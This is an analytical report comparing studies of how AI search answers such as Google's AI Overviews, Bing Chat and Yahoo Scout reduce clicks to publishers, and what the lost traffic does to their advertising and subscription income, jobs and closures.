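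The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison language. The fall was 16.53% when English was compared with Japanese over a shorter period. A February 2026 version of the paper compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, counted all page views instead of search visits, and found a fall of about 15%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan now treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect, because that edition's audience is so different. The direction seems fairly secure, but the size is less certain, particularly because English speakers may have taken up ChatGPT faster than German or French speakers, which would also have reduced their searches.

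The 5% fall is compatible with the 38% fall in the experiment, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google shows overviews for only some searches. Suppose that two-fifths of the search visits came from the United States and that overviews appeared on two-fifths of those searches. Then overviews would affect about one visit in six, and losing 38% of those visits would lower the total by about 6%.

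### A panel of American adults

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. The participants came from a random sample of home addresses and resembled the American public more closely than the experiment's paid volunteers did. They visited Google's results pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

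Panel members clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% without.

If clicks on citations and results are added together, people clicked in about 9% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one, or 40% less often with an overview. That difference is very close to the experiment's result, and the share of clicks that went to citations, about one in nine, was similarly small. The percentages are rounded and the methods differ, so the close match may be partly luck.

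Chapekis and colleagues make clear that the panel data cannot show that overviews caused the difference. Overviews appear more often for questions and longer searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. When the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, people still clicked less on pages with an overview. That rules out some alternative explanations, but not differences in purpose, which can be large even between searches of the same length.

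Another weakness is that the researchers did not save the pages their panel saw. They reran the searches on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks later, and assumed the results would be much the same. If a news story had since dropped off the results page, a click on it would not have counted as a click on a result. This may help explain why clicks were so rare in the panel, even on pages without an overview. The researchers also matched clicks with only the first three sources in each overview, so the true click rate for cited sources is probably somewhat above 1%.

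### Microsoft's figures for Bing Chat

Microsoft found the largest falls when it compared the click-through rates of publishers' links in ordinary Bing search and in Bing Chat, the product that became Copilot. Click-through rate is the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of times it was shown. Rijo reported that the rate in Bing Chat was 87% to 93% lower for websites of *The New York Times*, 83% to 91% lower for those of the Daily News group, and 51% to 94% lower for those of the digital publisher Ziff Davis.

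The numbers, like the crawl-to-referral ratios, come from the publishers' September 2026 brief in their copyright case. Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate how many clicks publishers lost to its product, so the figures are more credible than the publishers' own estimate would be. But the publishers' lawyers chose which figures to include, and they had an incentive to pick the most damaging ones.

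The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the product from the effect of what people use it for. People who type "New York Times" into Bing want to go to the newspaper's website, and nearly all of them will click. People who ask a chatbot to explain a court ruling may see the same newspaper cited beside one sentence. Because the two products receive different requests, the chatbot would have a lower click-through rate even if both worked equally well for publishers.

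A drop in click-through rate also doesn't mean that a publisher lost the same share of its visits. In a Microsoft survey quoted in the brief, 37.2% of Copilot users said they would otherwise have used conventional web search. If that is right, much of what people did in Copilot didn't replace a search, so publishers had no click to lose. People are not very good at reporting what they would have done, but the survey is a reason not to read the 90% figure as the fall in a newspaper's traffic.

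The brief also reports that 87.78% of ChatGPT users visit no outside website during a search, against 26.91% for Google. The Google figure is far below SparkToro's 68% and well below the 50% that Agarwal and Sen found when they hid the overviews. The brief probably counts something else, perhaps whole visits to Google that include several searches. ChatGPT clearly sends a smaller share of its users to other websites than Google does, but the size of the gap is hard to judge from these two numbers.

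### Why the results range from 5% to 94%

| Measurement | Product | Comparison | Fall in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | AI Overviews | All search visits to English Wikipedia, relative to German and French | About 5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | AI Mode | All searches, relative to Google's ordinary pages | About 31% |
| Agarwal and Sen | AI Overviews | Searches with an overview, shown or hidden at random | 38% to 40% |
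| Chapekis and colleagues | AI Overviews | Visits to results pages with and without an overview | About 40%, including clicks on citations |
| Microsoft, in Rijo | Bing Chat | Click-through rates of publishers' links, relative to Bing search | 51% to 94% |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different searches. The Wikipedia figure includes many searches in which nobody saw an overview, while the experiment and the American panel give figures for searches that showed one. A fall of about 40% on searches with an overview therefore does not mean that a publisher will lose 40% of its Google traffic, which also comes from searches without one.

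Bing Chat also had no list of ordinary results under its answers, so publishers depended on its notes for nearly all their clicks. Clicks would probably fall more there even if people used the two products for the same things.

The baselines also differ. The experiment's baseline is Google's page without an overview, while Microsoft's is a different product with different requests. The sources measure different things too, either clicks per search or click-through rates. If a results page with ten links gets one click for every two searches, the average click-through rate of its links is only 5%. Percentage changes in the two measures can therefore look comparable when they are not.

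The effect of AI overviews on clicks may also change over time, since Google keeps changing the overviews. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tracks how often people click on ordinary results when a search shows an AI overview. The rate fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% that December, then rose to 2.4% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). The article also notes that Seer's reports give different figures for the summer of 2025, so the exact course of the rate is uncertain. Even so, a recovery this large within two months suggests that no single measurement will stay accurate for long.

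The most reasonable estimate is that AI Overviews reduce clicks on the affected searches by about two-fifths, which is supported by both the one randomized experiment and the panel. There is no equally good estimate for chatbots. Their links clearly attract few clicks, but how many visits publishers lose depends on how many searches chatbots replace.

### Google's account of the same clicks

Google disputes that its AI features are draining traffic from the web. Liz Reid, who runs its search business, said in August 2025 that the total volume of organic clicks had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She added that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than before, meaning visits in which the user does not quickly return to the results. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, which quotes the statement, objects that she did not explain what "relatively stable"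 means.

The reasoning behind the quality claim is plausible. If the overview is enough for people who want only one fact, those who still click should be more interested and stay longer. A publisher might then lose its least valuable visitors and keep the rest.

Agarwal and Sen tested this in their revised paper and found no sign that the missing visits were less valuable than those that remained. People who clicked through from Google spent about as long on the website whether or not they had seen AI Overviews, and a similar share left almost at once (the bounce rate). They were also equally likely to return to the search page, which is Google's own test of a poor click, according to Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

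Reid's claim about total clicks is harder to refute, because the total depends on how many searches people make as well as how often they click. If AI Overviews reduce clicks per search by an average of 15%, the number of searches would have to rise by about 18% to keep the total steady, and it may well have risen that much. The total also covers every kind of website, so it could stay steady while news sites lose readers and shops or forums gain them.

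Google executive Nick Fox said in July 2026 that the company's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, points out that nobody outside Google can check this. Even three billion clicks a week would be little more than one for each monthly user of AI Overviews.

In November Reid, Google's head of search, said that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". In the same interview she gave examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't, according to *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026). She therefore accepts part of what publishers say, that Google's answers can substitute for some websites, and the disagreement is about how many.

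On 1 December 2026 Google began showing website owners the clicks they receive from its AI features, a change it announced in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Google also said that half of the sites that appear in these features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales checked this claim in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (2026), using websites he could access as a consultant to publishers. Most had a lower rate in the AI features, although he warns that his sites are not a fair sample of the web.

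Other early reports disagree. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites in which the click-through rate in Google's AI features was less than half of that in web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) collects reports from site owners who saw worse, equal or better rates, and concludes that the outcome depends on the search and the content.

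Google's claim could be correct without addressing the publishers' complaint. It is based on a count of websites, so a hobby site with ten clicks a day counts as much as a national newspaper. It also compares links near the top of the page with an average that includes results far down the list, which hardly anyone clicks. Some of the clicks may not come from citations. Wilson-Beales notes that overviews sometimes contain a box of news headlines, and that Google does not say whether its report includes clicks on them.

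Above all, the new data don't show how many clicks a publisher has lost. Suppose a newspaper used to receive 60 clicks from 100 searches and now receives 35 from the ordinary results and 3 from the overview. Google's report would show the 3 clicks and their click-through rate, but not the 22 lost clicks, which left no record. Wilson-Beales compared two periods and found that the sites he checked appeared more often in AI features in the later one, but that the click-through rate fell for most of them. A publisher that looked only at how often Google showed its links would have thought it was doing well.

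### Why news aggregators had the opposite effect

Publishers made similar complaints about Google News and other aggregators, which collect headlines and short extracts from many newspapers. They feared that people would read the headlines and skip the articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan explain that research on these services mostly found the reverse. Traffic to other publishers fell when Associated Press articles disappeared from Google News, and Spanish publishers lost readers when Google News closed in Spain in 2014.

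The aggregators helped publishers by showing readers stories they did not know were available. A person who saw ten headlines might find a story from a newspaper they had never visited, and they had to click to read it. The extracts lost publishers a few visits from people who were satisfied with the headline, but the aggregators brought in more visits than they took away.

An AI Overview also shows people sources they might not have known about, so it could bring a similar benefit. But it is designed to answer the question before the user reaches the links, which gives the user less reason to explore them. The Wikipedia results and the experiment both suggest that the lost visits outnumber the new ones. The aggregator studies are therefore a good reason to be cautious about publishers' predictions, but they are weak evidence about AI Overviews, which work so differently.

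The effect may also depend on who owns the AI. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) examined an AI search tool that a news publisher offered within its own archive. Readers opened fewer articles per search, much as they do on Google. But they searched more often, so each reader opened slightly more articles than before. Those extra searches took place on the publisher's own site, while extra searches in an AI Overview or a chatbot bring people back to Google or OpenAI.

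## What lost search traffic does to a publisher's income

A publisher that loses half of its clicks from Google loses less than half of its readers, because people also arrive through newsletters, apps and social networks. Its income may also fall by less than half, because some readers bring in far more money than others. Many publishers could survive Lanzone's 60% to 70% drop if it refers only to visits from search, but most could not if it refers to all visits.

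### Search visits and total visits

The magazine publisher People Inc. lost 70% of its visits from Google search in two years, according to *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), an article on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. That is the top of Lanzone's range. The company's "core sessions", which are visits to its 19 most important websites, fell much less, by about 30% over two years. They fell by 6% in the first year, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, and by 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026).

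People Inc. also depends much less on Google than it used to. Google search supplied about 70% of its traffic five years ago and about 30% at the end of 2025, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*. In August 2026 its chief executive, Neil Vogel, put the share at 21%, Digiday reported. If Google stopped sending readers, People Inc. would at first lose only about a fifth of its remaining visits. It could lose more later, because some people who now come directly must have first found its sites through a search.

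Chartbeat's figures for thousands of websites show the same gap between search and total traffic. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to a Reuters Institute report summarised in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, fell by 21%. But total page views at Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which describes such a fall as normal after an election year.

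Chatbots replaced little of the lost search traffic. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' referrals. Publishers made up more of the loss with readers who came directly or through email and apps, and with readers who moved from one article to another on the same site. This last group is a reason for caution about the 6%, because page views can hold steady while the number of visitors falls if loyal readers open more articles.

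Chartbeat's newest figures suggest that the decline in search traffic has continued. In the third quarter of 2026, search supplied 12% of page views at North American publishers, down from 21% a year earlier, while overall traffic held steady, according to *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). If the total was flat, page views from search fell by about 43%. Visits from Google search fell 34% worldwide the year before, though that figure covers more regions and only one search engine.

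Axios, itself a publisher, overstated most publishers' losses when it wrote in July 2026 that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites". Lanzone's figure is also an exaggeration if he meant all traffic, but it is about right for some publishers' search visits over two years.

### Which publishers lose the most

Small publishers have lost the most search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, according to Chartbeat. They fell 47% at sites with up to 100,000, and much less at larger ones. Axios attributes the difference to larger publishers' better-known brands and stronger direct relationships with readers. A small site may also have few pages that rank well, so it can lose much of its audience when the results for one or two searches change.

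People Inc. is a very large publisher and still lost 70%, so size is only part of the explanation. Its brands include Allrecipes, the finance site Investopedia and Verywell Health, which answer the kinds of questions an AI Overview can also answer. The company's earnings presentation put the "penetration" of AI Overviews at 82%, about twice the share of searches that triggered one in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

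Figures from Index Exchange, an online advertising marketplace, support this explanation. It counted how often 1,200 publishers offered an ad slot for sale in 2025. The number fell by 7% for news and politics, by 14% on average, and by 40% to 50% for health and careers, according to *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (Grant, 2026). Index Exchange says news is much less exposed to AI Overviews. Ad slots are an imperfect measure of visits because publishers can change the number per page, but such changes are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

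Review sites have also lost search traffic. At Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and the games site IGN, visits from unpaid Google results fell by about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after a 23% drop a year earlier, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). Together, the two declines cut those visits by about half in two years. The company's chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts that it was "not planning on a search recovery".

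The effect on local news is harder to assess because Grant could find no separate search figures for American local publishers, although the Local Media Consortium, an industry alliance, reports declines of 25% to 50% among its members. Some of the lost readers may matter little to income, because local advertisers gain little from reaching people in other states. When Google changed Discover in February 2026, Syracuse.com lost 36% of its article placements there, mostly in Florida and California, while its audience in New York State held steady.

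Some national brands may have gained search traffic. PPC Land's *USA TODAY Co. loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter* (2026) cites a study of 44 major American publishers whose combined search traffic rose by 5% after AI Overviews launched. The gains went mainly to a few institutional brands, so many of the 44 may still have lost visitors.

Older figures show smaller losses. In mid-2025 the trade association Digital Content Next surveyed its members, mostly large publishers, and found a median fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks compared with the year before. The Desk's *Google’s shift to AI summaries harming news publishers, DCN survey reveals* (2025) presented this as evidence of serious harm, but the decline was still at an early stage.

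### From one search to all searches

Agarwal and Sen's 38% fall in clicks applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches, the fall would be about 16% if overviews appear on 42% of searches, as in the experiment, and every search would otherwise produce 0.61 clicks. Without overviews, 100 searches would produce 61 clicks. With them, the 58 unaffected searches produce about 35 clicks and the other 42 produce about 16, for a total of 51.

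The overall fall in a publisher's search traffic is the share of searches with an AI overview multiplied by the fall in traffic from those searches. It therefore depends heavily on what the publisher writes about.

| Share of searches with an overview | Basis for the share | Fall in all clicks from Google |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Trending searches, in Xu and colleagues | 5% |
| 42% | The experiment | 16% |
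| 64.7% | Trending searches phrased as questions, in Xu and colleagues | 25% |
| 82% | People Inc.'s own figure | 31% |
| 100% | Upper limit | 38% |

These estimates assume that every website loses the same share of its clicks, but a site that usually ranks first could lose nearly half. Even if People Inc. lost half of its clicks on 82% of its searches, its Google traffic would fall by 41%, leaving 59 of every 100 visits. It actually has 30 left, so it would have had to lose about half of those 59 for some other reason.

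Overviews may simply do more damage to recipes and health advice than to the average page. But there are several other possible causes:

- Google has made its search more like a chatbot. Besides offering AI Mode, it announced in 2026 that it would sometimes take users straight into an interactive AI interface, according to the Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to search*.
- Changes to Google's ranking systems can move a site down the results, with or without an AI answer above them.
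- Some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. The share of people who use one for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to a survey across 48 countries described in Aspen Digital's *Platforms, Publishers & the Future of News* (2026).
- People may want less of what publishers offer. Jim Egan, the lead author of that survey's report, told Aspen Digital that the main force pulling audiences away from publishers was still the growth of social and video networks, and that AI was only "part of the story".

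Nobody has published figures that divide a publisher's losses among these causes. A company that attributes its whole fall in search traffic to AI Overviews is probably right that they reduced it, but it can't know that they caused all of the decline.

### How a visit earns money

Most visits earn money through advertising. While a page loads, software offers its ad slots to advertisers in an automated auction, a system called programmatic advertising. The winners usually pay per thousand views, so fewer visits mean fewer views to sell. Review sites also earn a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something.

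A single visit earns very little. People Inc.'s digital revenue was $288.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, and 久遠 reports that 43% of it did not depend on visits to the company's websites. The other 57% is about $164 million, or 10 cents for each of the 1.61 billion core sessions. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the revenue includes smaller sites whose visits aren't counted.

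Subscribers bring in much more money than other visitors. At USA TODAY Co., the newspaper group formerly called Gannett, the average digital subscriber paid $10.47 a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. The group also earned $79.8 million from digital advertising that quarter and averaged 158 million visitors a month, which works out at about 17 cents per visitor per month. One subscriber therefore brings in about as much as 60 visitors. But the median subscription rate across 166 publishers was only 0.6% in 2022, according to figures quoted by Grant, and it is presumably lower for people who arrive from a search to check one fact.

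A visit can also give the publisher information about the reader. An email address lets it send a newsletter, so the reader's next visit doesn't depend on Google. A record of what someone reads helps the publisher decide which subscription offer to make, and advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about. When an AI answer replaces someone's first visit, the publisher loses these later opportunities as well as the 10 cents.

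Ed Hyatt, who runs search strategy for *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, said in Guaglione (2025), *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’*, that "not every click is equal." Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., says search visitors earn the lowest advertising rates of any group and that many never come back. Reed hopes to negotiate a licensing deal with Google, so he has a reason to sound as if he could do without its traffic. Still, his account would help explain why advertising income has fallen more slowly than visits.

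At People Inc., digital advertising income fell by 8% in the third quarter while core sessions fell by 26%, so advertising income per session rose by about 24%. In the previous quarter, its income from open ad auctions grew even though sessions fell by 22%. Cross-Kovoor (2026), in *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow*, describes a "flight to quality", with advertisers moving money towards well-known publishers. People Inc. also sells advertising beyond its own sites, so higher prices may not explain the whole rise in income per session. If traffic keeps falling by a quarter each year, prices would have to rise by a third each year to keep income level, which seems unlikely to last.

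### Two publishers with the same loss

Suppose two publishers each earn $1 million a month and get 40% of their visits from search. The advertising publisher earns 10 cents from each of its 10 million monthly visits. The subscription publisher earns the same amount from each of its 2 million monthly visits, plus $10 a month from each of its 80,000 subscribers. Both then lose half of their search visits, or a fifth of all their visits.

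The advertising publisher immediately loses $200,000 a month. The subscription publisher loses $40,000 a month in advertising, while its existing subscribers keep paying. Its larger problem is a gradual loss of subscribers. If 3% cancel each month, it needs 2,400 new ones to replace them. If it used to find a quarter of these through search, it now gains 300 fewer each month. After a year it has about 3,100 fewer subscribers, and without a change in strategy its total would eventually settle at 70,000.

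| Fall in monthly income | Advertising publisher | Subscription publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20% | 4% |
| After one year | 20% | 7% |
| Eventually | 20% | 14% |

The subscription publisher is safer mainly because it has more time. If each company started with a 10% profit margin and kept its costs the same, the advertising publisher would start losing money at once. The subscription publisher would still be profitable after a year, which would give it time to find readers elsewhere. The example probably overstates the advertising publisher's losses in one respect, because it gives search visits the same value as other visits.

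A subscription publisher can also raise its prices. USA TODAY Co. had 16% fewer digital subscribers in June 2026 than a year earlier, but its income from them rose 6.8% because the average subscriber paid 34% more. Kristin Roberts, who runs the group's American media business, said nobody should expect such growth to continue indefinitely.

Publishers that rely on advertising are also trying to sell subscriptions. People Inc. has begun to introduce digital subscriptions, according to *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026). Subscriptions are likely to be harder to sell for recipes and celebrity news, which people can easily find free, than for specialist or local reporting.

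### Job cuts and closures

Business Insider is the clearest recent case of a large publisher linking job cuts to search. On 2 December 2026 it told employees it would cut about 25% of its staff. In a memo published in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), its chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that "search and social platforms send less reliable traffic" and that AI answers more and more questions directly. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had already cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, when Baesler's predecessor warned that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. If it hired nobody in between, these two rounds alone removed about two-fifths of the jobs it had before May 2025.

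Baesler blamed social networks as well as search, and he was also reorganising the company around specialist newsletters, events and a premium subscription. The layoffs may affect its journalism less than one would expect from the headline figure. A spokesperson said the newsroom would lose a smaller share of its jobs than other departments (Katz, 2026, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*).

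Other companies' cuts have less to do with search. People Inc. announced 195 layoffs in October, but it cited declining print revenue and a move away from print and older websites (Sunil, 2026, *People Inc. lays off 195 employees*). Its accounts support that explanation, with third-quarter print revenue down $25 million from a year earlier and digital revenue up $5 million. Ziff Davis will reduce its headcount by 10% this year, but it says AI now writes more than 90% of its proposed software changes, so it may simply need fewer people.

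USA TODAY Co.'s digital advertising income fell by about $8 million in the second quarter. Its finance chief named three causes of similar size: search, the loss of an advertising partner, and a platform's change of policy. As a rough estimate, search therefore cost the company about $3 million, or somewhat more, because growth elsewhere offset part of the loss. Total revenue fell by nearly $50 million in the same period, mostly for reasons unrelated to search advertising.

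In the third quarter, the advertising that depends most on search visitors fell by 32%, to roughly $100 million a year, a loss of about $12 million a quarter, again from several causes. Showing one more ad on an existing page costs a publisher almost nothing, so most of this lost revenue would have been profit. The group's adjusted operating profit, by its own measure, fell by about $21 million. Lost search traffic can therefore threaten jobs even when it accounts for a small share of the fall in revenue. The company announced $100 million in annual cost cuts, and Reed cited both inflation and changes in how people search as reasons, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. The company did not say how many jobs it would cut.

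The most severe losses are at small sites. Xu and colleagues mention the travel blog The Planet D, which shut down after its traffic fell by 90%, and the music site Stereogum, which attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising income to AI Overviews. These are the publishers' own accounts, and neither publisher could separate the effect of the overviews from that of other changes in Google's results. Nobody seems to have counted such closures, and small sites often disappear without an announcement. Chartbeat's averages may miss them too, since a site that closes stops being a customer.

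### Publishers that are holding up

Many newspaper executives appear less alarmed than Lanzone. In August 2026 the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism, and the consultancy Blue Engine Collaborative published a poll in which two-thirds of executives said Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic. A similar proportion expected those referrals to fall by at least 25% within a year, and nobody expected them to grow. For a newspaper that gets a third of its visits from search, a 25% fall in those visits would reduce total traffic by about 8%.

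Grant, who wrote up the poll, does not say how many executives answered, so the fractions may come from a small group. He argues that the worst of the decline is already over for newspapers, which seems optimistic given how much further search's share fell in Chartbeat's latest data. He has better evidence for his claim that the remaining audience is fairly loyal. According to the research firm Mather, news traffic has fallen for 18 months in a row, but publishers are losing casual readers faster than regular ones, who read as much as before or more.

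Income figures for 2025 were also better than the traffic figures. Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* reported that digital advertising revenue rose at most listed media companies in the third quarter, with People Inc. and BuzzFeed as notable exceptions. In a survey of local media, 72% of publishers said their digital revenue had grown or stayed flat in 2025, according to the Local Media Consortium's *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (2026). Flat revenue is a small loss after inflation. Both results also predate most of the falls in traffic reported in 2026.

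*The New York Times*, Reuters, News Corp and People Inc. were still increasing their revenue in November 2026, although they expected slower growth, according to Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos*. At People Inc., only digital revenue grew, and only because licensing income rose by about $17 million. News Corp's revenue grew by 6% in the third quarter, but profit at its News Media division, which doesn't include *The Wall Street Journal*, fell by 40%, to $18 million. A company's total revenue is therefore weak evidence that news can pay for itself.

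Search also still brings readers to some kinds of news. USA TODAY Co.'s coverage of the 2026 football World Cup drew 97 million page views, nearly 65% of them from search. But such events last a few weeks, and a newsroom has to pay its reporters all year.

### The "doom loop"

AI search could eventually damage itself by damaging publishers. If AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites and the income from them, publishers will employ fewer reporters. AI systems will then have less new information to draw on, and their answers will get worse. Kevin Delaney, editor in chief of *The San Francisco Standard*, made this argument to technology executives at a meeting in July 2026, Aspen Digital reported.

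Someone at Microsoft had already put it more strongly, writing in an internal document that large language models "are a product that destroys its supply chain." According to another passage, the company's AI content strategy had "started a 'doom loop'" that would hurt both its models and the web. AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* reports that *The New York Times* quoted these words in a court filing that became public in September 2026.

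Like Microsoft's click-through rates for Bing Chat, these passages come from a company with no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm, but the newspaper's lawyers selected them. AV Club attributes them only to an unnamed executive, so it isn't clear how senior that person was or whether colleagues agreed. The passages are also predictions and don't measure how much reporting has disappeared or how much worse the models have become.

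The evidence is strongest that AI answers reduce clicks and that lost visits reduce advertising income, although by less than many publishers imply. The evidence that lost income then leads to newsroom cuts is weaker, because companies can cut other departments first, as Business Insider did, and because print losses and social media also reduce newsroom budgets. Tom Rubin, who oversees content and intellectual property at OpenAI, told the same meeting that the disruption of news began long before AI. He has an interest in saying so, but Egan, who does not, also thinks AI is not yet the main cause.

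There is no good evidence yet that AI answers have become worse because publishers have less money. Tests like Xu and colleagues' audit would probably not detect such a decline, because an answer can match its sources perfectly when the sources leave out something important. Suppose a local newspaper can no longer afford to send a reporter to school board meetings. An AI answer about a school closure would rely on the board's announcement. It might repeat the announcement accurately without mentioning that parents had found a mistake in the budget, and a parent who asked about the closure would have no way to notice the omission.

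That makes the problem harder for the market to correct. If answers became obviously worse, users would complain and AI companies would have a reason to pay for reporting, but they have much less reason to pay for stories that nobody knows are missing. At the July meeting, a participant from the technology industry said that ensuring good information was "not emerging as important enough" to compete for engineers' time.

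The loop may also be slowest where publishers have lost the most traffic. Health, careers and how-to sites have so far lost a much larger share of their traffic than news sites, but a good explanation of how to prune roses stays useful for years after its publisher closes. AI companies could rely on old pages like that for a long time before their answers got noticeably worse. News goes out of date within days, so cuts to reporting would affect answers much sooner.

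## Whether better links can send readers back

Lanzone wants AI companies to give their sources stronger links. They could accept this more easily than most other remedies because nobody would have to agree on a price. Yahoo designed its AI search product around the idea, and Google made the links in its AI answers more prominent several times in 2026. Neither company appears to have published figures showing how many more readers publishers get as a result.

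### How Yahoo Scout works

Yahoo launched Scout in the United States on 27 January 2026, at first as a test version. Its main language model is Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft's Bing supplies open-web pages on which Scout can base its answers, and Yahoo adds its own material, such as share prices, weather forecasts and news. Yahoo stopped building its own search technology in 2009 and handed the work to Microsoft. With Scout, Yahoo again decides how to rank and present sources, but it still uses Bing's index, according to Search Engine Land's *Yahoo debuts Scout, an AI search and companion experience*.

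A Scout answer is mostly paragraphs, with tables, lists and pictures where they suit the question. Wide blue highlights cover parts of the text, and a user who hovers over one sees the source and can click through to it. Each answer also has a "featured source" in a purple "Read more" section. If a parent asked about the school closure, the sentence with the closing date might be highlighted in blue and link to the newspaper's report.

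Scout did not always include links where a user would expect them. Before the launch, Search Engine Land's reviewer asked it how websites improve their search rankings and got an answer with citations throughout. When he then asked for sources on the subject, Scout mentioned some but left out obvious links, and added them only when he asked how to reach the sites. Yahoo agreed that it had missed opportunities to link.

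Scout may also send people to websites by answering less. Near Media's *Scout*, an early review, found that the tool doesn't answer every question and often refers users to a website instead, which makes a zero-click search less likely. This is one reviewer's impression, but these referrals could matter more than the color of the links.

On 10 November Yahoo rebuilt its main search engine around Scout. The new version, Pivot Search, lets users switch between a Scout answer and ordinary results with the full list of links. It offers the AI answer for questions that seem to benefit from one, such as comparing two options or following step-by-step instructions, Schwartz reported. Such questions also bring readers to review and how-to sites, which have lost more search traffic than most news sites.

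### How Scout earns money

Scout is free and shows ads at the bottom of some answers. The ads are sold through Microsoft's advertising system, and advertisers pay per click. At launch, Yahoo was testing them on only a small percentage of searches, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo can also earn a commission when someone buys a product through Scout's shopping links.

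The commissions put Yahoo in competition with some of the publishers it wants to help. In its launch announcement, Yahoo (2026) described a shopping tool that recommends products by drawing on expert articles and user discussions, and promised "No more opening endless tabs". Suppose a review site pays someone to test ten vacuum cleaners and earns a commission when readers follow its links to a shop. If Scout summarizes the test and the reader buys through Scout's link, Yahoo gets the commission. A prominent link to the review would send the site only the readers who doubt the recommendation or want more detail.

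Lanzone also hopes that Scout will keep sending users to Yahoo's other services, Fortune reported, and Scout's answers can include material from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo's news pages. Any future figure for clicks from Scout would need to separate visits to other publishers from visits to Yahoo.

### What Scout has sent to publishers

When Scout launched, Yahoo told Search Engine Land that it didn't yet know how often users would click through to publishers. It expected a click-through rate well above the industry average, and it planned to give publishers data on how often Scout showed their links and how often people clicked them.

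Yahoo does not appear to have published a figure since then. It claimed in a November press release that Scout's links are more prominent than those of any other AI answer engine, according to Editor and Publisher's *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026), but prominent links may still attract few clicks. Yahoo advertises its generosity to publishers, so it would have good reason to release an impressive number, and the lack of one is mildly discouraging. However, it may just regard the data as commercially sensitive.

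The number of people who use Scout is unclear too. The 250 million often mentioned alongside it is Yahoo's entire monthly US audience. Scout had produced 3 billion answers by 10 November, or about 10 million a day. Some of these may have appeared without anyone choosing Scout, because Yahoo planned to add its summaries to ordinary Yahoo searches.

Even excellent links in Scout would do little for publishers as a whole. If readers had clicked Scout's links three times per 100 answers, roughly the rate for citations in AI Overviews, Scout would have sent about 10 million visits a month to all websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia alone lost about 100 million search visits a month after Google introduced AI Overviews. If Scout had matched Google's rate for results without an overview, 61 clicks per 100 searches, it would have sent about 190 million visits a month.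 But these visits would be spread over the entire web, and many would only replace clicks that Yahoo's ordinary results used to produce.

### Google's changes to its links

Google matters much more because of its size, and it was already changing its links before Scout existed. In December 2025 it added more links to AI Mode's answers, and short explanations of why a page might be worth visiting, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025). Early in 2026 it added lists of the linked articles, with descriptions and pictures, that pop up when a desktop user hovers over the sources. Ammon News' *Google’s AI search results will make links more obvious* reported that Robby Stein, a vice president of Google Search, wrote that testing had shown the new design to be "more engaging". He may have meant that more people opened the articles,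 or only that more people hovered over the links.

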